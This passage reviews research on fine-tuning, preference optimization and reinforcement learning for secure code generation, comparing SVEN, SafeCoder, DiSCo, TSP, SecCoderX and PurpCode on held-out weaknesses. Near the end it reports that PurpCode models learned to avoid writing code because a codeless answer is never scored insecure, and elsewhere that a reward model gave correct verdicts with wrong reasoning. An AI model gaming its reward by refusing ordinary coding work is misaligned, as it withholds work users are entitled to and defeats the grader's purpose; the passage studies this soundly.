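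For each SafeCoder pair, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the task that didn't mention security. A program then compared the two versions token by token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a number) and marked the tokens that differed. The marked tokens made up about 9% of the code in SafeCoder's own pairs. These marks form a mask, which limits the security training to the marked tokens.

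For the repaired program, SafeCoder minimizes a likelihood loss:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}}, i)$$

Here $i$ is the task description, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is everything before it, $m_t$ is the mask and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. The loss falls as the model gives the repaired tokens a higher probability. For the flawed program, SafeCoder minimizes an unlikelihood loss:

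$$L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\left(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}}, i)\right)$$

The unlikelihood loss falls as the flawed tokens become less probable. SafeCoder adds the two losses for each pair and mixes the pairs with ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model keeps its other abilities. On StarCoder-1B, the full method produced a security rate of 92.1%, compared with 79.9% without the masks and 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss.

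SVEN uses similar masks but doesn't change the model's weights, so strictly speaking it isn't fine-tuning. It trains two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, which the model processes before the user's prompt. One prefix steers the model toward secure code and the other toward insecure code. The training makes the changed tokens more probable under the matching prefix than under the opposite one, and penalizes departures from the original model on unchanged code. Each prefix is only about 0.1% of the model's size, too small to hold much new knowledge, so any gain on a held-out weakness probably comes from something the model had already learned.

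### What a key size can teach

He and colleagues illustrate their method with a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption system. The flawed version generates a 1024-bit key, which is a case of inadequate encryption strength (CWE-326). The repaired version generates a 2048-bit key, the recommended minimum. The programs are otherwise identical, so the mask covers only the number of bits.

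Suppose for simplicity that each number is a single token and that the model initially gives 1024 a probability of 0.6 and 2048 a probability of 0.3. The likelihood loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − 0.6), or about 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 for 1024 and 0.9 for 2048, the losses fall to about 0.11 and 0.05. The calculation would be the same if the numbers were image widths, and it includes nothing about attackers or why 1024 bits are too few.

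Several rules would fit this pair equally well. The model could learn to write 2048 in this function call, which would not help elsewhere. It could learn to prefer larger keys, which would be misleading in elliptic-curve cryptography, where a 256-bit key is strong. Or it could learn to choose whatever strength experts currently recommend, which would also help with outdated encryption algorithms, but only if the model already knew the recommendations. The loss does not favor the last rule over the others, so which one the model learns depends on the other training examples and on what it associates with these tokens from pretraining.

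SafeCoder's results for this weakness look more like the first rule. Its dataset had seven pairs for CWE-326: three in Python, three in Go and one in Java. One test task in each language asked for an RSA key or its size. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, SafeCoder raised StarCoder-1B's security rate from 83% to 100% in Python, but lowered it from 54% to 24% in Go and left it at zero in Java. This is one small model with very few examples, but it did not reliably make the same choice in Go as in Python, even though it had examples in both.

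In one of SVEN's pairs, the repair for cross-site scripting passes a visitor's text through a function called `escape` before putting it in a page. The model has probably seen functions with that name in many programs, so a preference for `escape` can carry over to new code more easily than a preference for 2048.

### SVEN's results by scenario

Both studies build their tests on scenarios, or unfinished programs, that Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote to test GitHub Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. The team took 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous and wrote three scenarios for each, in C or Python, where a naive completion could contain the weakness. They based some scenarios on MITRE's examples or the documentation of the static analyzer CodeQL, and invented others. Of the 1,084 valid programs Copilot produced, 44% contained the tested weakness. The team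 checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and did not check whether the program worked as intended.

He and Vechev sampled 25 completions per scenario, discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile, and checked the rest with CodeQL, repeating the process ten times. On the nine trained weaknesses, the secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four held-out weaknesses from the Copilot tests, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 more from another collection.

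| Held-out weakness | Scenarios | Effect of the secure prefix | Related training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-119, memory buffer errors | 3 | Large gain on one | Two child weaknesses, CWE-125 and CWE-787 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 3 | Large gain on all three | Functions whose names begin with `safe_` |
| CWE-732, incorrect permissions | 3 | One fell by 19.9 points, others flat or slightly up | None obvious |
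| CWE-798, hard-coded passwords and keys | 3 | Large gain on two | None obvious |
| 13 other weaknesses | 17 | Clear gain on five, others about the same | Varies |

CWE-119 was nominally held out, but its child weaknesses, out-of-bounds reads and writes, were both in the training data. In the scenario that improved, the model has to fetch an item from an array, and the task is much the same in the scenarios for out-of-bounds reads.

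He and Vechev think the deserialization result, which looks more impressive, probably comes from similarities in function names. All three scenarios ask a Python program to load YAML data, and Pearce and colleagues say the sensible test is whether it calls `safe_load`. SVEN's training data never includes that function, but it does include others whose names begin with `safe_`. Matching names is useful because programmers often name safe functions this way, but a model that relied on it would miss a safe function with an ordinary name.

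Those three scenarios also make up a quarter of the first held-out test. If each had risen by 50 points, for example, they would account for 12.5 of the 23.7 points gained overall.

The results on hard-coded passwords are better evidence that the training carried over more broadly. In one scenario, the program must decide whether a user is a moderator. CodeGen often wrote the required password directly into the code. With the secure prefix, it was more likely to read the password from a configuration file, although none of the nine trained weaknesses concerns passwords. In the example that He and Vechev print, however, the program compares the user's password directly with the one in the file, so the file holds readable passwords, which is a related weakness.

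The 19.9-point drop came in a scenario about saving a file with restricted access, one of the more distant tests. It is an exception to the claim by He and Vechev that the secure prefix "does not deteriorate" the model's security on held-out weaknesses, though that claim may hold on average.

Among the 13 other weaknesses, the clear gains were in hashing a password, filtering HTML, requesting a web address supplied from outside, storing a password in a cookie and parsing XML. Filtering HTML is close to cross-site scripting, which was in the training data. None of the other four is as close to a weakness in that data.

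XPath injection is a more informative case. XPath is a language for querying XML documents, and the flaw works like SQL injection. About a quarter of SVEN's training programs concerned SQL injection, but the model's security rate on XPath injection stayed about the same, as it did for code injection and for log entries containing outside text. Each of these weaknesses had only one scenario, and the rate could not have risen much if the original model already wrote secure code. Still, the model improved on cookies and XML parsing but not on XPath, which would be surprising if it had learned a general rule about keeping user text separate from commands.

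If SVEN had learned a general difference between secure and insecure code, its insecure prefix should also have made held-out weaknesses more common. It did, but the effect was much smaller than on trained weaknesses. The prefix lowered the security rate by 22.3 points on trained weaknesses and by 8.7 and 4.3 points on the two held-out sets.

### SafeCoder's results

He et al. report that SafeCoder improved security on trained weaknesses by about 30 percentage points. Models trained with SafeCoder reached security rates of around 90%, which was 21 to 30 points higher than the same models after ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers then tested four of the six models on ten weaknesses left out of training, using 15 Python scenarios.

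| Model | Main tests, without → with SafeCoder | Held-out weaknesses, without → with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% |

On average, these four models gained about 25 points on the main tests and less than 2 on the held-out weaknesses. He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder "does not achieve strong generalization across different CWEs".

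Mistral-7B is the exception, with a gain of 9.7 points. In a test of 15 scenarios, one scenario going from always insecure to always secure adds 6.7 points to the average, so one or two scenarios could have produced most of this gain. Model size does not explain it, because CodeLlama-7B is about as large and barely changed. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), a later study of a different training method, reports a worse outcome for plain fine-tuning. In a test meant to measure generalization to unseen weaknesses, one model produced 58 vulnerabilities after plain fine-tuning, up from 30.

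### Why the two studies disagree

SafeCoder's training data covered seven of the 17 weaknesses held out of SVEN's training, including memory buffer errors, deserialization and XML parsing. Seven of the 11 held-out scenarios in which SVEN clearly helped involved these weaknesses, so SafeCoder's held-out test consisted mostly of cases in which SVEN had made little difference.

This is partly a problem with the catalog. Related CWEs make it hard to separate training weaknesses from test weaknesses, as Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPI*, a later study that shares three authors with SafeCoder. They also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method of this kind had shown strong generalization across CWE categories.

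But four of SVEN's successes remained in SafeCoder's test, and SafeCoder's training data included all of SVEN's. Different starting points may explain why the gains did not reappear in the averages. SVEN's baseline had only been pretrained, whereas SafeCoder's baselines had also had ordinary instruction tuning, which by itself raised security rates on the main tests by 3 to 10 points. On the three YAML scenarios, ordinary tuning raised StarCoder-1B's average security rate from 31% to 100% without any security pairs. Almost any training on decent code might therefore have produced SVEN's gain on deserialization.

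SafeCoder's ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method) allow a more direct comparison. In one, He and colleagues kept the training method but used only SVEN's security data. Across all 60 main scenarios, StarCoder-1B reached 74.1%, compared with 62.9% after ordinary tuning. Phi-2 reached 69.2%, slightly below its 69.9% after ordinary tuning. The table gives simple averages of the published rates for individual scenarios, which show where StarCoder-1B improved.

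| Type of scenario | Number | Ordinary tuning | With SVEN's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weakness in a trained language | 18 | 72% | 89% |
| Trained weakness in a new language | 12 | 33% | 63% |
| Held-out weakness | 30 | 67% | 68% |

Training on Python and C examples often helped with the same weakness in another language, but the results were inconsistent. The security rate for path traversal rose from zero to 100% in JavaScript but stayed at zero in Ruby and Java. The rate for command injection in Ruby rose from zero to 96%, while the rate for cross-site scripting in JavaScript reached only 1%.

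The model's scores on the held-out weaknesses hardly changed. In 17 of the 30 scenarios it already scored 96% or more, which left little room for improvement. But in the other 13 the average gain was under 3 points, and seven of the scores stayed at or near zero. The model's score also fell from 87% to 55% on CWE-915, the parent entry of prototype pollution.

The average gain was also about one point in the 14 held-out scenarios written in Python or C, so a new language does not explain the poor result. All of that gain came from array indexing under CWE-119, the weakness whose child weaknesses were in the training data. This is probably the clearest evidence in either study that the repairs that carried over were mostly familiar ones. However, it comes from one small model, and He and colleagues' figures for Phi-2 are totals, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

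Results on individual scenarios can also change sharply. Trained on SVEN's data alone, StarCoder-1B wrote secure database queries in Go every time. After He and colleagues added their own data, which included eight Go examples of SQL injection, it did so only 5% of the time. Its rate of secure password hashing in Python fell from 93% to 3%, even though the added data had 23 Python examples for the same CWE. This may be because the examples taught it to replace an outdated hash function with a modern fast one. That works for checking files, but passwords need a deliberately slow function.

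Results can vary with the choice of test scenarios, even for weaknesses included in training. Li and colleagues used the Secure-Instruct benchmark to test a CodeLlama-7B model fine-tuned with SafeCoder. On weaknesses that both Secure-Instruct and SafeCoder cover, the model's security rate was about 68%, compared with 91.2% in SafeCoder's own tests. An average over 12 or 15 scenarios is therefore an unreliable measure of how a model handles a whole group of weaknesses.

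Both studies also relied on CodeQL. He and Vechev left out scenarios that needed a human judge, and He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select their new training pairs and to grade the results. As with Secure-Instruct, this reliance limits what either result can show, but it does not by itself explain why the results differ. The way each study counted programs may explain a little of the difference, because He and Vechev counted each distinct program once, while He and colleagues removed only programs that did not parse or compile.

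A program can also pass the security check without working correctly. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) measured how often SVEN's programs were both secure and correct. SVEN had a lower rate than the original CodeGen on 11 of 33 prompts for trained weaknesses, even though its security rate was at least as high on all 11. In one cross-site scripting task, every SVEN program was secure but only 4% were also correct, while 18% of the original model's programs were both.

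*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that SVEN and SafeCoder reduced the functional correctness of CodeLlama's programs by more than 50%. He et al. had reported almost no loss for SafeCoder, but they measured security and correctness on different tasks. Most of the weaknesses in the 2025 evaluation were in the training data. For weaknesses left out of training, neither SVEN's nor SafeCoder's figures show how many of the secure programs also worked.

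### Tracing gains back to the training data

*An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of Secure-Instruct, looked for the source of the gains but did not hold out any weaknesses. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on repaired C and C++ code from 4,900 security fixes, without masks or flawed examples. They tested the models on 52 scenarios, 23 of them from the Copilot tests, covering 11 CWEs in total.

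The overall gains were small. With the best settings, fine-tuning raised CodeGen2's security rate from 56.0% to 62.4% in C and from 62.4% to 64.2% in C++, and CodeLlama's from 60.4% to 60.7% in C and from 59.7% to 65.1% in C++. These rates cover only programs that compiled, and fine-tuning often made programs less likely to compile. In CodeLlama's best C++ setting, the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 out of 780 attempts because many more failed to compile.

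Results varied widely by weakness. Most improved, most clearly path traversal, with a gain of around 35% for CodeGen2. CodeQL found no vulnerable programs for improper input validation (CWE-20). For CWE-119, the team also trained models on different numbers of fixes for that weakness alone. With one training method, increasing the number of fixes from 100 to all 507 raised CodeGen2's security rate in C from 62.5% to 79.2%, but lowered it in C++ from 81.2% to 62.5%. More examples of a weakness therefore did not reliably help even when the test was on the same weakness, though each rate came from at most 90 programs.

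To see what the models had learned, the team searched the training data for code resembling their secure answers. In a task about reading from an array, CodeGen2 gave 16 secure answers before fine-tuning and 19 after. The training data contained 88 snippets with a similar check on both ends of the array, including one almost identical to the model's own line. In a task about removing spaces from the end of a string, CodeLlama gave six more secure answers after fine-tuning, and the search found 203 snippets with a similar loop.

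Pattern matching explains the array example well. The second example is weaker evidence for it, because the search looked for any loop that used a common function for detecting spaces. The snippet the team shows moves forward through a string, whereas the model's secure answer starts at the end and uses the string's length to avoid running past the beginning. The models had also read a lot of C code before fine-tuning, so a search of the fine-tuning data alone cannot show which of these habits they learned from fine-tuning.

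## Self-play, preference and reinforcement learning tests

SVEN and SafeCoder learned from fixed pairs of programs. Newer methods train a model to prefer one program over another, or let it write its own programs and then score them. These methods might work better on unfamiliar weaknesses, because the model can practice on mistakes it would actually make. Two of them, DiSCo and TSP, reduced vulnerabilities in tests on weaknesses left out of training, but we can't tell how different those weaknesses were from the ones in the training data. The main tests of three other methods, SecCoderX, SRCode and PurpCode, did not separate trained weaknesses from untrained ones.

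### How preference optimization works

Preference optimization trains a model to give a preferred answer a higher probability than a rejected one. In security training, these are a secure and an insecure program for the same task. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, it minimizes this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

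Here $x$ is the task, $y^+$ is the secure program and $y^-$ is the insecure one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a program, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. The loss falls when the secure program gains probability relative to the insecure one.

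In the earlier example, two programs differ only in the size of an RSA key. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the probability of 2048 from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers that of 1024 from 0.6 to 0.05, with everything else unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.03 for $\beta = 1$.

DPO can make the secure choice less likely, a side effect that SafeCoder's likelihood loss guards against. Suppose the probability of the secure choice, 2048, falls from 0.3 to 0.15, while that of the insecure choice, 1024, falls from 0.6 to 0.03. The DPO loss still falls, to about 0.10, because the insecure choice's probability fell further. A model can therefore lower this loss partly by writing something that is neither of the two programs.

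### DiSCo: naming the weakness first

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to build DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 pairs of Python programs covering 431 CWEs. The prompts combined 534 security issues, taken from MITRE's website and the documentation of two static analyzers, with 75 Python libraries that often cause security problems. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote an insecure program, a repaired version and a short explanation of both. The analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit, found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly repaired programs. GPT-4o then revised the programs using the analyzers' reports, which reduced the share to 12.7%.

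The team first fine-tuned smaller models to write a security note followed by the secure program. The note names a CWE, describes it, and explains why one version of the code is vulnerable and the other is not. A second stage, localized preference optimization (LPO), then trained the models to prefer the secure program. LPO needs no frozen copy of the model. It compares the two programs only on the tokens that differ:

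$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m_t^+ \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid y_{<t}^+, x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m_t^- \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid y_{<t}^-, x)$$

Here $m^+$ and $m^-$ are masks like SafeCoder's, $|y|$ is a program's length, and $x$ now includes the security note. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the target margin in favor of the secure program. LPO adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the remaining tokens of the secure answer to keep the model from producing unusable code.

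The masks accounted for most of LPO's advantage over DPO. On SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks, CodeQL or Bandit found at least one problem in 56.3% of the programs from the original StarCoder2-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on DiSCo reduced this to 31.6%. Adding DPO left it at 31.8%, while adding LPO reduced it to 11.4%. Without the extra fine-tuning loss, the figure was 8.0%, but the share of basic programming problems that the model solved on its first attempt fell from 38.9% to 27.4%.

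When Hasan and colleagues removed the notes, the insecure share rose only from 11.4% to 12.2%, less than expected if the model used the notes to work out what could go wrong. Its score on basic programming fell much more, to 18.8%. The notes seem to have helped the model write working programs, but most of its preference for secure code did not depend on them. The team did not repeat this comparison on held-out weaknesses, where notes might matter more.

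For their held-out test, the researchers removed every DiSCo example labelled with a CWE that appears in SecurityEval or in LLMSecEval, another set of tasks. They then trained StarCoder2-7B with LPO on the remaining examples. The table shows the share of programs with at least one reported problem.

| Test | Original model | Trained without the tests' CWEs | Trained on all of DiSCo |
|---|---|---|---|
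| SecurityEval | 56.3% | 16.6% | 11.4% |
| LLMSecEval | 65.8% | 18.5% | 12.6% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement remained after the removal, a far better result than SafeCoder's. But the test counted any problem the analyzers reported, not just the weakness the task was meant to bring out, so some of the improvement may involve weaknesses that were still in the training data.

The labels are also a poor guide to what an example teaches. One DiSCo pair, for a task to write a function that downloads a web page, is labeled CWE-327 (broken or risky cryptography). The repaired version no longer requests an outdated encryption protocol. It also adds a time limit, error handling and certificate verification, whose absence MITRE lists separately under CWE-295. A model could therefore still learn to verify certificates from this pair even if every example labeled CWE-295 were removed.

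Hasan and colleagues credit the breadth of DiSCo for the result, since CWEs are "intertwined". DiSCo covers hundreds of CWEs, so many of those removed probably had a close relative among those that remained. The researchers do not report how many examples or CWEs they removed. They also used the same analyzers to revise the training programs and to grade the results, and they did not check whether the programs in the held-out test worked. They did not try ordinary fine-tuning on the reduced dataset, so we cannot tell whether preference optimization caused the transfer.

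A later paper, *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested three DiSCo-trained models mainly on C and C++ tasks, although DiSCo contains only Python. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL as its checker, the share of programs without a reported vulnerability rose by 3, 4 and 27 percentage points. On the C and C++ tasks in CWEval, which counts only programs that are both secure and correct, all three models scored 4 to 6 points lower than before the training. Training on Python may have weakened the models' C skills, so the CWEval result doesn't reflect security alone. But it suggests that a drop in CodeQL warnings can overstate how much of the training has carried over.

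### Tree-like Self-Play and its held-out test

*Learn from Your Mistakes* introduced Tree-like Self-Play (TSP), which builds the rejected programs from the model's own attempts. TSP starts from a secure program and looks for risk nodes, places where a programmer could easily have gone wrong. For example, if a C program copies text with `strncpy`, which limits the number of characters copied, the place just before the function's name is a risk node because the model could instead write `strcpy`, which has no limit. The researchers used a language model to mark risk nodes in 1,353 corrected functions from DiverseVul, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities. On a sample, the language model's labels agreed closely with human experts' labels.

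At each risk node $v$, the current model continues the program in its own way. TSP then treats the original program $y$ as the preferred answer and the model's version $y'_v$ as the rejected one:

$$L_v = \log(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad z = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y'_v \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'_v \mid x)}$$

Because $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ equals $-\log \sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the model from the previous round, $p_{\theta_t}$, as the frozen copy. The two programs share all the text before the risk node, so only what follows affects the loss. TSP averages the loss over a program's risk nodes. After each round, the new model writes the next set of rejected programs.

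The published TSP algorithm does not check whether a rejected program is insecure. If the model wrote a different but equally safe continuation, TSP would still train against it, and this would happen more often as the model improved. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that the model's own attempts become less useful as negative examples over time.

To test generalization, the team trained three models on examples covering 110 CWEs and tested them on 150 C and C++ samples representing 40 other CWEs. A language model judge counted the vulnerabilities in each model's programs. In the table, "plain self-play" also uses the model's own attempts as rejected answers, but without risk nodes.

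| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain self-play | TSP | TSP compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 | −47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 | −14% |

TSP had the lowest vulnerability count for all three models, but the improvement over the original model was large only for CodeLlama, which accounts for 30 of the 39 vulnerabilities that TSP removed. The abstract gives a reduction of 24.5%, which is about the average of the three models' percentage reductions. The introduction gives 32%, which matches CodeLlama's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning rather than over the original model.

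The differences for the Qwen models are small enough to be chance. The number of files with at least one vulnerability fell from 26 to 21 for the 7B model and from 29 to 27 for the 3B model. CodeLlama's drop from 51 files to 27 is less likely to be chance. But CodeLlama is the oldest of the three models and had the most vulnerabilities to begin with, so there were more basic mistakes to correct.

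Errors by the judge add to the uncertainty, since language models often flag safe code as vulnerable. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on four collections of labeled code, telling it which weakness to look for. On average, 59% of the programs it flagged had the weakness according to the labels. The TSP paper does not name its judge or report the judge's accuracy. A judge that made mistakes at this rate could easily produce or hide a difference of four or five vulnerabilities.

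It is also unclear what the team held out. One passage describes the 40 CWEs as previously unseen. Another calls them "all 40 CWE types in CodeQL's standard benchmark", chosen because they are widely considered critical, which would not guarantee that they were absent from training. The first description is more plausible, because DiverseVul covers 150 CWEs, exactly the sum of 110 and 40. The researchers do not list the 40, so readers cannot check how many have a parent or sibling among the 110, though the number is probably high.

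### The claim of abstract principles

The TSP researchers write that their method "forces the model to internalize abstract security principles". Their own breakdown by weakness suggests that it learned something narrower. On a C and C++ test drawn from DiverseVul, they compared TSP with plain self-play:

| Weakness | Plain self-play | TSP |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in debugging code (CWE-215) | 38 | 4 |
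| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 36 | 16 |
| Unchecked return value (CWE-252) | 12 | 0 |
| Memory buffer errors (CWE-119) | 32 | 20 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 11 | 16 |
| Unchecked return value leading to a null pointer error (CWE-690) | 7 | 14 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 3 | 7 |

TSP did best on flaws where the mistake and its fix are usually on the same line or close together, such as a missing check on a return value. It did worse than plain self-play on several flaws that can span many lines. In a use-after-free error, a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it. Each line can look correct on its own, so finding the error requires tracing the memory from its release to its later use. Transferable judgment depends heavily on this kind of tracing, because a programmer has to know where a value has been before working out what an attacker could do with it.

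Two pairs of results in the table are especially hard to explain if the model learned general principles. Memory buffer errors fell, but out-of-bounds reads, which CWE classifies as a type of memory buffer error, rose. A model that had learned to check both ends of a buffer should have improved on both. Unchecked return values disappeared as a separate weakness, but cases where they led to null pointer errors doubled. The judge may have labeled similar flaws inconsistently, in which case the breakdown would be weaker evidence of what the model learned. The researchers blame a "value network" that misjudges intermediate steps, but the method they describe has no such component.

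Tests in other languages give better evidence that TSP taught more than the names of C functions. The team took models trained only on C and C++ and tested them in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. Vulnerabilities fell from 106 to 57 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 93 to 41 for the 3B model. This fits SafeCoder's finding that training often helps with the same weakness in a new language. However, this test did not hold out any weaknesses. The counts for CodeLlama (115 before and 94 after) are also identical to those reported for the C and C++ test, so one set may be a mistake.

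### Why ordinary fine-tuning made the Qwen models worse

The TSP paper attributes the higher count for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after ordinary fine-tuning to overfitting, and suggests that this kind of training tends to make models memorize particular fixes. Memorization could explain why training did not help with new weaknesses, but it does not easily explain why both Qwen models became so much worse.

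The other results also fit poorly with memorization. In the test of four other languages, fine-tuning raised the counts from 106 to 140 and from 93 to 107, even though the team had not chosen those tasks to avoid trained weaknesses. Models that had memorized fixes for familiar weaknesses should have done better there, unless the fixes were tied to C. Plain self-play, which uses rejected answers, also left both Qwen models worse than the originals on held-out weaknesses, so the problem was not just a lack of negative examples.

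A simpler possibility is that the models picked up the general habits of the training code. The three original models had 64, 30 and 37 vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning brought these counts closer together, to 50, 58 and 56, and plain self-play brought them closer still, to 42, 41 and 46. The training data consisted of functions from real C and C++ projects in which developers had repaired one known flaw. These functions could still contain other mistakes or rely on safety checks elsewhere in the project. Imitating such code might improve CodeLlama and make the stronger Qwen models worse.

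The fine-tuned Qwen models may also have written more complete programs. Their first-attempt scores on HumanEval rose from 51.6% to 73.3% and from 49.8% to 61.2%, so fine-tuning made them better at completing tasks. An unfinished program that never reaches the risky step has no vulnerability to count. TSP's 7B model scored only 55.0% on HumanEval, so part of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning might come from writing less. The researchers don't report how long the C and C++ programs were or whether they worked. The ordinary fine-tuning runs also used twice TSP's learning rate and allowed inputs only a quarter as long, so the two methods differed in more than the loss.

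Training on examples of secure code can therefore make a model less secure, at least with this dataset and these settings. Ordinary fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since it almost halved the insecure share for StarCoder2 on DiSCo. TSP also looks better when compared with the fine-tuned models than with the original ones. A developer deciding whether to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would care more about the drop from 30 vulnerabilities in the original model to 26 with TSP than about the gap between TSP and the 58 with ordinary fine-tuning.

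### Reinforcement learning with a security grader

Reinforcement learning does not need a secure program to imitate. The model writes several programs for a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. SecCoderX and PurpCode both use a method called GRPO, which compares each program's score $r_i$ with the others for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

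Training raises the probability of programs with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for those with a negative one. If all the programs receive the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that does not recognize a new class of vulnerability will give safe and unsafe programs the same score. Even a perfect grader cannot help if every program the model writes contains the flaw. The model would then have to infer the safe choice from what it learned about other weaknesses.

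Wu and colleagues built SecCoderX around a reward model, a language model trained to grade code. They chose this over static analyzers, which are slow and often cannot handle incomplete programs. They trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model on existing collections of vulnerable and safe code. It takes a program and the number of the CWE to check for, then writes an analysis and a verdict. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 24,000 programming tasks, each likely to lead a model to write code with one of 24 CWEs.

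The full reward also depends on whether a program resembles what the model wrote before training. A secure program of similar length whose structure matches the original by 80% earns 7.6 points. An insecure one of similar length earns 2, and an empty program earns −3, even though it contains no vulnerability. Rewarding resemblance prevents the model from scoring well by writing nothing, but it also favors small, local repairs. A flaw that needs a different design, as prompt injection often does, would be harder to fix without losing points for structure.

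SecCoderX improved results modestly without making the models less useful. Wu and colleagues measured an "effective safety rate", which weights each secure program by how well it works. SecCoderX raised the average rate across two benchmarks from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. SafeCoder lowered the rate for all three models.

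None of these figures separates out weaknesses beyond the 24 used in training, so we can't tell from them whether the training carried over to others. The researchers conclude that knowledge of secure coding is "already latent" in the models and that the reward brings it out. If so, the reward would have much less knowledge to bring out for a novel class.

Two examples from Wu and colleagues also show how hard it is to recognize judgment from the outcome. In one, the original model copies text with `strcpy` into a buffer that is large enough, and the trained model uses `strncpy` with a length it has calculated. Wu and colleagues defend the change on the grounds that the text might grow between the two steps. This is possible in some programs, but a habit of avoiding `strcpy` would have produced similar code. In the other example, the reward model correctly labels a function as vulnerable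 but gives as its reason that the function writes to memory before checking the position. The printed code checks the position first. During its own reinforcement learning, the reward model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, which does not ensure that the analysis behind them is correct.

ProSec, which Xiangzhe Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses preference optimization on artificial tasks designed to provoke insecure code. One version of its dataset covers 12 CWEs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProSec raised CodeLlama's share of secure programs on CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, from 64.5% to 77.0%, but the model's average score for doing what the task asked fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. On CWEval, the share of secure programs also fell, from 23.5% to 16.0%. The tests did not hold out any of the weaknesses ProSec trained on, so neither the gain on CyberSecEval nor the drop on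 CWEval cleanly measures transfer.

Quan and colleagues' method, SRCode, rewards individual tokens. A much larger model marks the parts of a program that make it secure, and each marked token earns a small bonus. If the larger model finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole program. The training data cover 14 CWEs in C and C++. On CWEval, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that were both secure and correct rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python.

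The researchers attribute this to "transferable and generalizable structured security reasoning" and describe earlier methods as memorizing patterns. The improvement in Python suggests some transfer between languages. However, they did not test any weakness deliberately left out of training, so their results cannot support the contrast with earlier methods. A bonus for particular tokens could just as easily teach the model to write familiar defensive code wherever it seems to fit.

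*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to teaching the catalog of known weaknesses directly. The researchers first trained models to go through relevant security rules before answering. When asked to load a YAML file, for instance, the model should mention CWE-20, improper input validation, and choose `yaml.safe_load`. They then used reinforcement learning, with Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru grading code security. The models soon learned to avoid writing code, since an answer without code is never insecure, so the researchers reduced the reward for refusals to 0.8.

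The largest version, PurpCode-32B, wrote secure code in 94.8% of cases on CodeLMSec, compared with 78.1% for the best of five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. On CWEval's Python tasks, where programs also had to work, it scored 48.0%, compared with 84.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PurpCode's weaker general programming ability.

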